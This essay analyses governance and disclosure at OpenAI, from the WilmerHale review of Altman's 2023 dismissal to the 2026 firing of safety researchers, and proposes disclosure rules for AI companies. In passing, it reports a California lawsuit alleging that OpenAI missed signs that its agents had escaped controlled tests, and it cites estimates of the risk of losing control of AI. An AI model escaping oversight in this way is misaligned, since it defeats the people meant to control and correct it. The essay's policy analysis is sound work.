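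Severn Trent, a British water company, is a closer parallel in one respect, because its regulator had to rely on what the company told it. Ofwat sets water companies' prices using performance data that the companies report, and it can't afford to audit them. Between 2000 and 2005 Severn Trent's water business gave Ofwat false data. Ofwat fined it £35.8 million, and in 2008 the company pleaded guilty to two criminal charges and was fined another £2.2 million. Its industry peers named it Utility of the Year in 2009.

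*Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair After an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) compares how two management teams at Severn Trent handled the scandal, one much better than the other. It found support for several of the theory's recommendations. However, five of the six interviewees were senior managers, who had reason to say the company had recovered, and an award from other water companies is weak evidence that customers had forgiven it.

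In both cases the company admitted a specific offence in court. When OpenAI began its repairs, it was much less clear what had gone wrong, because people disagreed about whether the failure was Altman's conduct or his dismissal. A thorough diagnosis would have had to examine both.

### What WilmerHale found

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal for his return. The new board chose two directors who had joined under the same deal, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee it. Taylor wrote in an OpenAI update (2023) that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The firm started on 8 December 2023. It was hired to review Altman's dismissal and his and Brockman's removal from the board, and it also examined management and governance complaints that had reached the old directors. It interviewed dozens of people, including former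 directors, and read more than 30,000 documents.

On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary several paragraphs long. According to this summary, WilmerHale found that:

- trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and this had led to the dismissal
- the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers
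- they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns
- they had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

The last finding, that the conduct "did not mandate removal," means only that the board was not obliged to dismiss its chief executive. WilmerHale thought the board was entitled to dismiss him, and the summary doesn't support the conclusion that he did nothing to deserve removal.

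WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the board's decision and reasons, meaning that the directors had dismissed Altman because they thought he wasn't candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right, no example of what he had told them, and no explanation of why they stopped trusting him.

The finding about safety has a similar limit. It concerns the directors' motives, so it doesn't resolve Toner's later claim that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. WilmerHale could have settled that question, but the public still doesn't know whether the firm looked into it.

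It isn't clear that a written report ever existed. OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, covered a call between Taylor and reporters and wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report and that OpenAI had released only a summary of it. OpenAI's own text doesn't mention a report, only that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". The New Yorker reported in its April 2026 investigation that the firm delivered its findings orally and never wrote a report. There is also a dispute about who received those briefings. If The New Yorker is right, the fullest record of the findings may be whatever Taylor, Summers and the lawyers wrote down or remember. Summers left the board in November 2025 for unrelated reasons.

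### Did the review close the matter?

OpenAI can reasonably argue that its repairs met the test. Neither Taylor nor Summers had taken part in the dismissal. They hired a large outside firm, gave it access to documents and witnesses, and published some conclusions that didn't help Altman, including one about the November announcement. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and that the episode was "simply a breakdown in trust". The directors then backed Altman and Brockman unanimously.

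There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy. JD Journal, a legal news site, noted while the review was under way that boards often prefer law firms for this kind of work because legal privilege protects the findings. Witnesses who feared retaliation would have had more reason to talk if they didn't expect their statements to be published. But these reasons justify withholding names more than findings.

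Critics question the review's independence. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave if he didn't come back. If the two directors had recommended dismissing him again, they would have risked losing the company. Nobody has shown that this influenced them. Still, OpenAI reinstated Altman before investigating him, so WilmerHale could only confirm or upset a decision that the board had already made. Siemens, by contrast, changed its chair and chief executive while investigators were still at work, though the comparison is a little unfair because prosecutors already had strong evidence of crimes there.

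Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #12*, written after Hagey's account appeared in 2025. He argues that if her account is correct, any responsible board would have dismissed Altman, and that otherwise the directors must have lied about what happened. He leaves out the possibility that they were honestly mistaken. Some of the evidence in Sutskever's memo was second-hand, and WilmerHale faulted the board for not making a full inquiry.

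His best example avoids that problem, though. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley, another director, thought Toner should leave the board over an article she had written. According to Hagey, McCauley had said no such thing. The directors could check this by asking each other, without relying on screenshots from Murati. A law firm can also investigate such an allegation in a few interviews, and one sentence in the summary would have been enough for the public to know whether WilmerHale believed it.

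Musk's lawyers were still attacking Altman's credibility more than two years after the review ended, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. A published report might not have prevented that, but it would have given jurors and reporters an outside firm's findings to compare with the testimony. On Gillespie and Dietz's account, OpenAI did well on speed, since the review took three months, but badly on transparency. They predict that poor transparency alone is enough to make a diagnosis harmful.

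### New directors and new rules

OpenAI announced its first reforms on the same day as the review's findings. Altman regained his seat on the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The new directors had far more experience governing large organisations than the directors who had dismissed Altman, but less background in AI safety than Toner or Sutskever.

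Anyone can check who the directors are and what they did before, but it is much harder to tell whether they could dismiss Altman. The board still had the legal power to do so. Mowshowitz thinks that power means very little in practice, and the events of November 2023 support his view, because the old board had the same power and still had to reinstate him. Appointing more experienced directors might prevent another badly planned dismissal, but it doesn't stop the staff from threatening to leave again.

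OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Ten weeks later, Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. In March 2024, the company had been inviting staff to report problems while threatening the savings of those who left and spoke about them. Gillespie and Dietz warn about this sort of contradiction. OpenAI dropped the agreements only after journalists had exposed them, which by the same theory does less to restore trust than dropping them unprompted.

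The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman with concerns that he might be using OpenAI to raise the value of other companies he had invested in. It asked for documents going back to 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. The letter is not evidence of wrongdoing, but if legislators had to ask how the policy worked two years after OpenAI announced it, the public probably couldn't find out either.

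### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the reform that bears most directly on its safety claims, the Safety and Security Committee, on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The committee's members from the board were Taylor, Seligman, Adam D'Angelo and Altman, so the chief executive would help examine his own company's safety practices.

In September 2024 Altman and Taylor left OpenAI's safety committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined Seligman and D'Angelo as a member. Company leaders now brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns.

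This was an improvement, and more relevant than hiring distinguished directors. Someone accused of misinforming the board about safety reviews no longer helps to judge those reviews, and the committee can constrain him by delaying a release. In Gillespie and Dietz's terms, this limits distrust, which they recommend after an alleged breach of integrity.

Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has used its power to delay a release, because the public would know of a delay only if someone announced it. If the committee has never delayed one, its members may have been satisfied every time, or they may have been unwilling to intervene. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed or allowed with conditions, and doing so would reveal nothing about its models.

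The committee can also judge only what it hears about, and most of that comes from OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether one of the committee's main sources still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The disagreement may be about what counts as a team after a reorganisation, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether the committee is getting the same information as before.

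Paul Christiano, a researcher with deep expertise in AI safety, joined the committee in September 2026. He sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the company's agreement with the attorneys general requires at least one new director to do. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that the nonprofit's other nine directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the commercial company's board. It interprets the appointment as public relations after the Hugging Face break-in, because Christiano was appointed only about six weeks before the deadline.

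Christiano would be an odd choice if OpenAI only wanted good publicity. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also said that joining wasn't an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment should earn OpenAI little trust until outsiders can see what the committee does with him on it.

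### The second crisis

An early test came three weeks after Christiano joined, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak and colleagues named the committee first in their letter because it oversees safety.

Judged by the four stages, OpenAI's response was poor from the beginning. The company opened with an accusation, and it has relied on its own investigation and kept the evidence private. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Some of the evidence must stay private because it includes personal messages and possibly trade secrets. That would be a good reason for the committee to hire an outside investigator, who could read the messages and publish a conclusion about whether the researchers had broken a rule that existed at the time.

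OpenAI has gone furthest on evaluation, which Gillespie and Dietz consider optional. The four outside groups it named in November 2026 will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems, and OpenAI has published rules on their conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These assessments could make its technical safety claims easier to check than they were in 2023. But both of OpenAI's leadership crises were about how it treats people who disagree with its leaders, which is outside the groups' job. Siemens's monitor examined the controls on its managers. An equivalent at OpenAI would look at what happened to reports made through the hotline, and at whether the committee had ever told Altman no.

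## What must a board disclose now, and which rules would help?

No law forced OpenAI to explain why it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 or three safety researchers in 2026. American law treats the loss of a chief executive mainly as news for shareholders, so the strictest disclosure duties fall on publicly traded companies, and OpenAI is still private. Even a publicly traded company does not have to give the reason. Newer AI laws cover private companies but mostly address dangerous models.

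### What a listed company must report

Listed companies in the United States report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a public document called Form 8-K. Under Item 5.02 of the form, a company has four business days to report that its chief executive, president, or head of finance, accounting or operations has retired, resigned or been terminated. The same deadline applies to the other highly paid executives it names in its annual pay disclosures. In their guidance, SEC staff treat taking away an officer's duties as a termination even if the officer keeps the title, but they don't require a company to report mere discussions of a resignation.

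The company doesn't have to say why an executive left. The SEC had proposed requiring a reason, but it accepted commenters' objections and dropped the proposal when it adopted the current rule in March 2004. Some commenters had pointed out that a reason such as illness could embarrass the person leaving. Others feared that an executive who disputed the published reason might sue for defamation, or that reporting a quarrel between two officers over strategy would interfere with how companies normally make decisions.

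Companies must disclose more about departing directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or is removed for cause, the company must briefly describe what happened. It must show the director that description by the day it files. If the director disputes it in writing, the company must publish the letter within two business days. The accounting firm PwC reproduces staff guidance that cites a 2007 order against Hewlett-Packard and counts even a dispute over procedure as such a disagreement. For example, a director might object to how the chairman and colleagues dealt with another director accused of leaking.

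If OpenAI had been a listed company when its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, the form would have been due on Friday 24 November, because the Thursday was Thanksgiving. OpenAI announced the deal for his return on the Tuesday night. Three days later, the board could have filed the one-sentence reason it had already published, and it would not have broken any rule about executives.

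The rules about directors might have led to more disclosure. If OpenAI had been a listed company, it would have had difficulty arguing that Toner and McCauley had no disagreement with its practices when they left the board. Either of them could then have corrected the company's description of the disagreement by letter, and the public might have read their side within weeks instead of waiting six months for Toner's podcast interview. The rule gives directors the right to reply but doesn't require them to.

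A stock market listing would have made no difference for the three researchers. Item 5.02 covers only directors and certain senior officers, so a company could dismiss all its safety testers without filing anything under it.

### Why lawyers prefer silence

Coombs cites McDonald's as a good example because it disclosed that it had dismissed Steve Easterbrook over a relationship with an employee. The SEC (2023) still charged both McDonald's and Easterbrook over what shareholders were told about the dismissal.

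The charge against the company concerned its disclosure of Easterbrook's separation agreement. McDonald's had found that he broke its policy, but the agreement, worth more than $40 million, treated his dismissal as "without cause", which let him keep share awards he would otherwise have lost. According to NYU Law's summary of the order, McDonald's told shareholders that the termination was without cause and described the terms, but didn't tell them that it had used its own discretion to classify the dismissal that way.

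Easterbrook's offence was closer to the one OpenAI's directors alleged against Altman. In July 2020 McDonald's discovered other relationships with employees that he had not disclosed during its first investigation. He paid a $400,000 penalty and accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director. The company paid no fine because it had cooperated and recovered the money. Neither Easterbrook nor the company admitted or denied the findings.

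The order is a weak basis for any general duty to explain a dismissal. It rests on the rules about executive pay, so a board that pays a departing executive nothing unusual can ignore it. Two SEC commissioners also objected that the charge against the company relied on "a novel interpretation" of those rules, according to Investment Executive's *SEC charges ex-McDonald's CEO over firing disclosure*.

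Fraud law also encourages boards to say little. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise announcing a departure without giving a reason, rather than giving a partial one. OpenAI's phrase "not consistently candid" told the public more than a bare notice would have, but at a listed company it would also have exposed the directors to more legal risk.

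### What listing changed at Nvidia and Anthropic

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost and regained its chief executive within 11 days in November 2026. On 12 November it announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* noted that the company gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* reported the same day that the board had been preparing to oust him, amid an investigation into a personal relationship with someone whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. Huang disputes the suspicion.

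The chair then said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but within days the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). In a statement on 23 November, Nvidia attributed the decision to talks that had satisfied the directors about his "candor and ability to lead". It also said that input from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

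Nvidia's shareholders got two prompt, dated announcements from a board with clear authority to make them. That was better than what OpenAI's staff got in November 2023, when they heard from the directors, the chief operating officer and two interim chief executives. But outsiders had to learn the likely reason for Huang's exit from the press, and Nvidia's assurance about national security has the same weakness as many safety claims. It rests on input from unnamed officials about evidence the company didn't describe.

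Nvidia reinstated Huang before its investigation was over, as OpenAI had with Altman. A committee of independent directors will carry the investigation "to conclusion", but the statement includes no promise to publish the findings. The board has also set up another committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Those are sensible controls, but shareholders can't tell whether they address the problem until they know what it was.

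Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. If its board now removed Dario Amodei, the company would have four business days to report his removal and could omit the reason. It would probably not have to report dismissing the people who write its risk reports.

Listing exposes Anthropic to lawsuits from more investors if its safety claims are false. Anti-fraud law already covered private share sales, including the one that Altman's dismissal interrupted at OpenAI, but a listed company has far more shareholders and a public share price that reacts to news. But investors can recover losses only for false statements that matter to an investment. A false statement about testing for biological weapons might hardly move the price until something went badly wrong.

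### What a private AI company owes

OpenAI's heaviest obligations come from the two attorneys general who could have blocked its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's published terms require the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can attend the commercial board's meetings. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

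Dismissing a chief executive probably doesn't count as a change in governance, since the rules stay the same. The attorneys general can raise a dismissal at their next meeting with OpenAI, but the terms don't require the company to explain it to the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models, with stricter duties for those earning more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework.

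SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with anyone a report accuses. That exception would have been useful for the 2023 complaints about Altman.

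The law would probably not have protected Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because OpenAI's complaint was about their dealings with outsiders. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks that limit is probably sensible, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. The limit leaves an awkward gap, because the companies are inviting private evaluators to do work that a government inspector might otherwise do, and an employee who tells an evaluator too much has less protection than one who tells an inspector.

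New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident but leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. Neither state's law treats a leadership crisis as an incident.

European rules address governance a little more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage systemic risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits signatories to assign responsibility for those risks at every level, including the board. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the Act. Unlike California's law, it protects some people who go public, for example after the authorities have failed to act in time. But it may do little for a researcher in San Francisco, because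 European lawmakers wrote it for people working in the EU.

Officials can also force individual companies to answer questions. On 1 October 2026, the day OpenAI dismissed the researchers, Reuters reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company over cybersecurity incidents. He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta brought the case under the state's general law against unfair competition, which applies to both private and listed companies. If he wins, OpenAI could face penalties for misleading safety claims. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and does little to help people decide which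 of a company's current claims to believe.

### Eight candidate rules

Several changes could narrow these gaps. People involved in the two cases or commenting on them have proposed some, and the others are inferences from existing law and research on trust. The table shows where each change comes from and the closest existing duty.

| Candidate rule | Where it comes from | Nearest existing duty |
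|---|---|---|
| Name the type of reason within four business days | Inferred; the SEC dropped a similar duty for executives | Item 5.02, for some directors' departures |
| Say whether any published safety claim is affected | Inferred from accounting rules | Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, for financial statements |
| Restate which safety commitments still hold | Inferred | SB 53, when a risk framework changes |
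| Tell staff before the public | Communication professionals, after November 2023 | None |
| Publish a review's terms and findings | Inferred from Gillespie and Dietz | None |
| Notify a regulator in confidence | Inferred | OpenAI's undertaking to Delaware |
| Don't gag departing directors | Inferred, extending *A Right to Warn* from employees | The director's letter under Item 5.02 |
| Publish written rules for work with outside evaluators | Korbak and colleagues asked for clear rules; publication is inferred | None |

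Requiring disclosure of only the type of reason would not be enough, since OpenAI gave that both times. In 2023 the board cited a lack of candour within the hour, and in 2026 the company cited the mishandling of sensitive information on the day of the dismissals. The public still didn't know what Altman had been less than candid about, or what sort of information the researchers had mishandled. A useful rule would require disclosure of both the conduct and its subject, such as "gave the board inaccurate information about safety reviews". That phrase would have ruled out several of the theories that spread in November 2023, though it wouldn't have won over Murati, who already knew the details.

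The rule about safety claims has the best model in existing law. Under Item 4.02, a listed company that finds an error making its published accounts unreliable must say within four business days which accounts investors should stop relying on and briefly explain why. If the outside auditor reported the error, the company must also ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's statement, and must publish the letter. Similarly, after removing a senior leader or anyone who produces its safety evidence, an AI company could say whether any published claim had become unreliable, and the evaluators who had worked on that claim could reply.

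This would have been difficult for OpenAI's directors in November 2023. If Hagey's account is right, Toner already knew that Altman had overstated the joint safety board's approvals for GPT-4. The board could truthfully have said that it no longer relied on some reports about safety reviews and was checking whether any public statement depended on them. It might have found that none did, since Altman's alleged misstatements were to directors and colleagues. Even so, the public would have learned of the problem 16 months earlier, and Lightcap would have found it much harder to rule out safety as a reason for the firing the next day.

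In 2026, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. This statement addresses the motive but leaves open whether OpenAI still stands behind the safety cases that Wang helped lead, or the information that Korbak gave METR about the Hugging Face break-in. If it does, OpenAI could have said so in one sentence.

The weakness of restating commitments is that a company can do it without acting on them. After Altman's return, OpenAI could have repeated its promise of a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team without giving the team any more chips. To be informative, the restatement would have needed a figure for how much the team had received so far. For the 2026 dismissals, even a restatement without a figure would have been informative. OpenAI named its outside assessors 46 days after the dismissals and gave them less access than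 Altman had promised. If OpenAI had been required to say in early October whether the promise stood in its original form, outsiders would have learned much sooner that it might not.

Telling staff first is courteous, but it would have done little in either case. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner wrote in LegalTech News that even Microsoft heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public. Earlier notice would have made OpenAI's employees angry sooner, without giving them more information than everyone else. In 2026 the researchers complained that internal communications had frightened their colleagues, so the problem was the message rather than its timing. A listed company could tell staff only a few minutes before the public anyway, because thousands of employees would otherwise hold news that could move the share price.

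Publishing the terms of a review would have helped more, with almost no downside. In December 2023 OpenAI could have listed the questions it had put to WilmerHale. Readers of the March 2024 summary could then have seen whether the firm had to decide if Altman misinformed the board about safety, or only why the directors dismissed him. The findings matter too, but a board has more excuses for withholding them and few for withholding the questions. A rule requiring boards to publish the terms would have had no effect by itself in 2026, because OpenAI relied on an internal investigation. Companies would also have to be required to commission an outside review whenever they dismiss safety staff over contacts with evaluators or regulators.

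Confidential notice to a regulator addresses the directors' best excuse for silence in 2023, that they were protecting Murati. They could have shown her screenshots to Delaware's attorney general, who oversaw the charity. The attorney general could then have confirmed publicly that the board had supplied documented reasons, without endorsing them. This would have partly answered the charge that the directors had no case, but probably too late, because the staff revolted over a weekend. There was more time in 2026, but by mid-November California's attorney general was suing both the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm. A company won't willingly give confidential material to its opponent in court, so the notice would need to go to an office that doesn't bring such cases, or to Delaware alone.

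A ban on agreements that silence directors would address only the first crisis. Directors owe a duty of confidentiality while they serve, and a company can extend their silence by contract when they leave. The public doesn't know what Toner, McCauley and Sutskever agreed to. A sensible rule would protect what former directors say about safety and oversight while keeping trade secrets protected. A federal rule already provides part of this by forbidding anyone, including a private company, to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. No equivalent rule protects someone who wants to warn the public that a board can't trust what its chief executive tells it about safety.

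Written rules for work with evaluators would have mattered most in October 2026, when OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about whether there was a policy to break. But clear rules can also be very restrictive. OpenAI could, for example, forbid employees to speak to an outside evaluator without a lawyer present. Publication is therefore worth adding to what the researchers asked for, because evaluators and regulators could then see how restrictive OpenAI's rules were and compare them with Anthropic's.

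### Objections

The risk of defamation suits was one reason the SEC backed away in 2004, and that risk is real when the person leaving is rich and the evidence is second-hand. But American brokerage firms have a similar duty. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file a notice, Form U5, with the industry's regulator, FINRA, stating whether the broker resigned or was discharged and, if discharged, why. Brokers do sue over these notices, but in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), New York's highest court gave firms complete protection from defamation claims over what they write on the form.

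Giving AI companies complete legal protection for their statements about departures would be a mistake, because a company could then smear a safety researcher without being held liable. It would be safer to protect only statements that the company honestly believes, especially if the person leaving could publish a reply alongside them. Requiring companies to show people the stated reason before publishing it might also have given the three researchers a chance to answer the rumour about the board memo. That would be stricter than the rule for directors, which lets a company wait until the day it files.

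Privacy is a poor reason to withhold the general cause of an executive's departure, since a board could protect the details by saying only that the executive left for health or personal reasons. Some boards would use this explanation to hide misconduct, but they would then be making a false statement, which is legally riskier than silence.

Legal privilege is harder to get around. Communications between a company and its lawyers are confidential, but a company that publishes a law firm's conclusions can lose that protection for related documents, which opponents in court could then seek. This gives boards a reason to ask for oral briefings and short summaries, as OpenAI's board apparently did. A company can avoid some of the problem by hiring one investigator to establish the facts for publication and separate lawyers to advise on liability. That costs more, and witnesses will say less to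 an investigator who plans to publish.

SB 53 already contains a workable compromise on security. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same approach would suit the 2026 dismissals. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported the same day that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could have confirmed a description that general with little risk to security.

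The most serious objection is that these rules might stop boards from acting, and a board that never uses its power is not a safeguard. The directors who dismissed Altman were few and inexperienced, and they kept their plans secret because they thought he would block them. If they had been required to justify themselves in four days, they might have left him in place. Disclosure rules would also be hardest on directors with the least support. A company's management has a legal department to help it when it dismisses a researcher, while a charity's outside directors may have no staff.

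How much this matters depends on why a board hesitates. Hesitation is a benefit if the board has a weak case, but if it has a strong case and no help presenting it, the remedy is to give directors their own lawyers and budget. The analysis in LegalTech News recommends outside advisers for any decision of this size. According to that analysis, Delaware courts look favorably on boards that consult advisers, and OpenAI's directors probably did little consulting. Four days isn't long to prepare an explanation, but the directors chose to act on 17 November.

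Boards could also avoid the rules by persuading people to resign, so any duty to explain should cover resignations as well as dismissals. CBS News' report that Nvidia's directors were preparing to oust Huang suggests how small the difference between the two can be.

Finally, more information doesn't reliably produce more trust. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a muted and sometimes negative effect. Governments aren't AI companies, but Gillespie and Dietz likewise expect a frank report to reduce trust at first. Disclosure should aim for people to trust the claims that deserve it, so a rule that lowered confidence in a badly tested model would be working as intended. This evidence would count heavily against disclosure if the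 aim were instead to make people trust OpenAI.

A company that admits a safety claim has become unreliable looks worse than a competitor that never checks. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to impose the same duty on every large developer at once. The SEC can reach only Anthropic and other listed companies, and the attorneys general's terms bind only OpenAI. A state law like SB 53 applies to both, so California's legislature could add the rules on safety claims and evaluators without creating a new regulator. Legislators would need to watch the law's threshold, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less.
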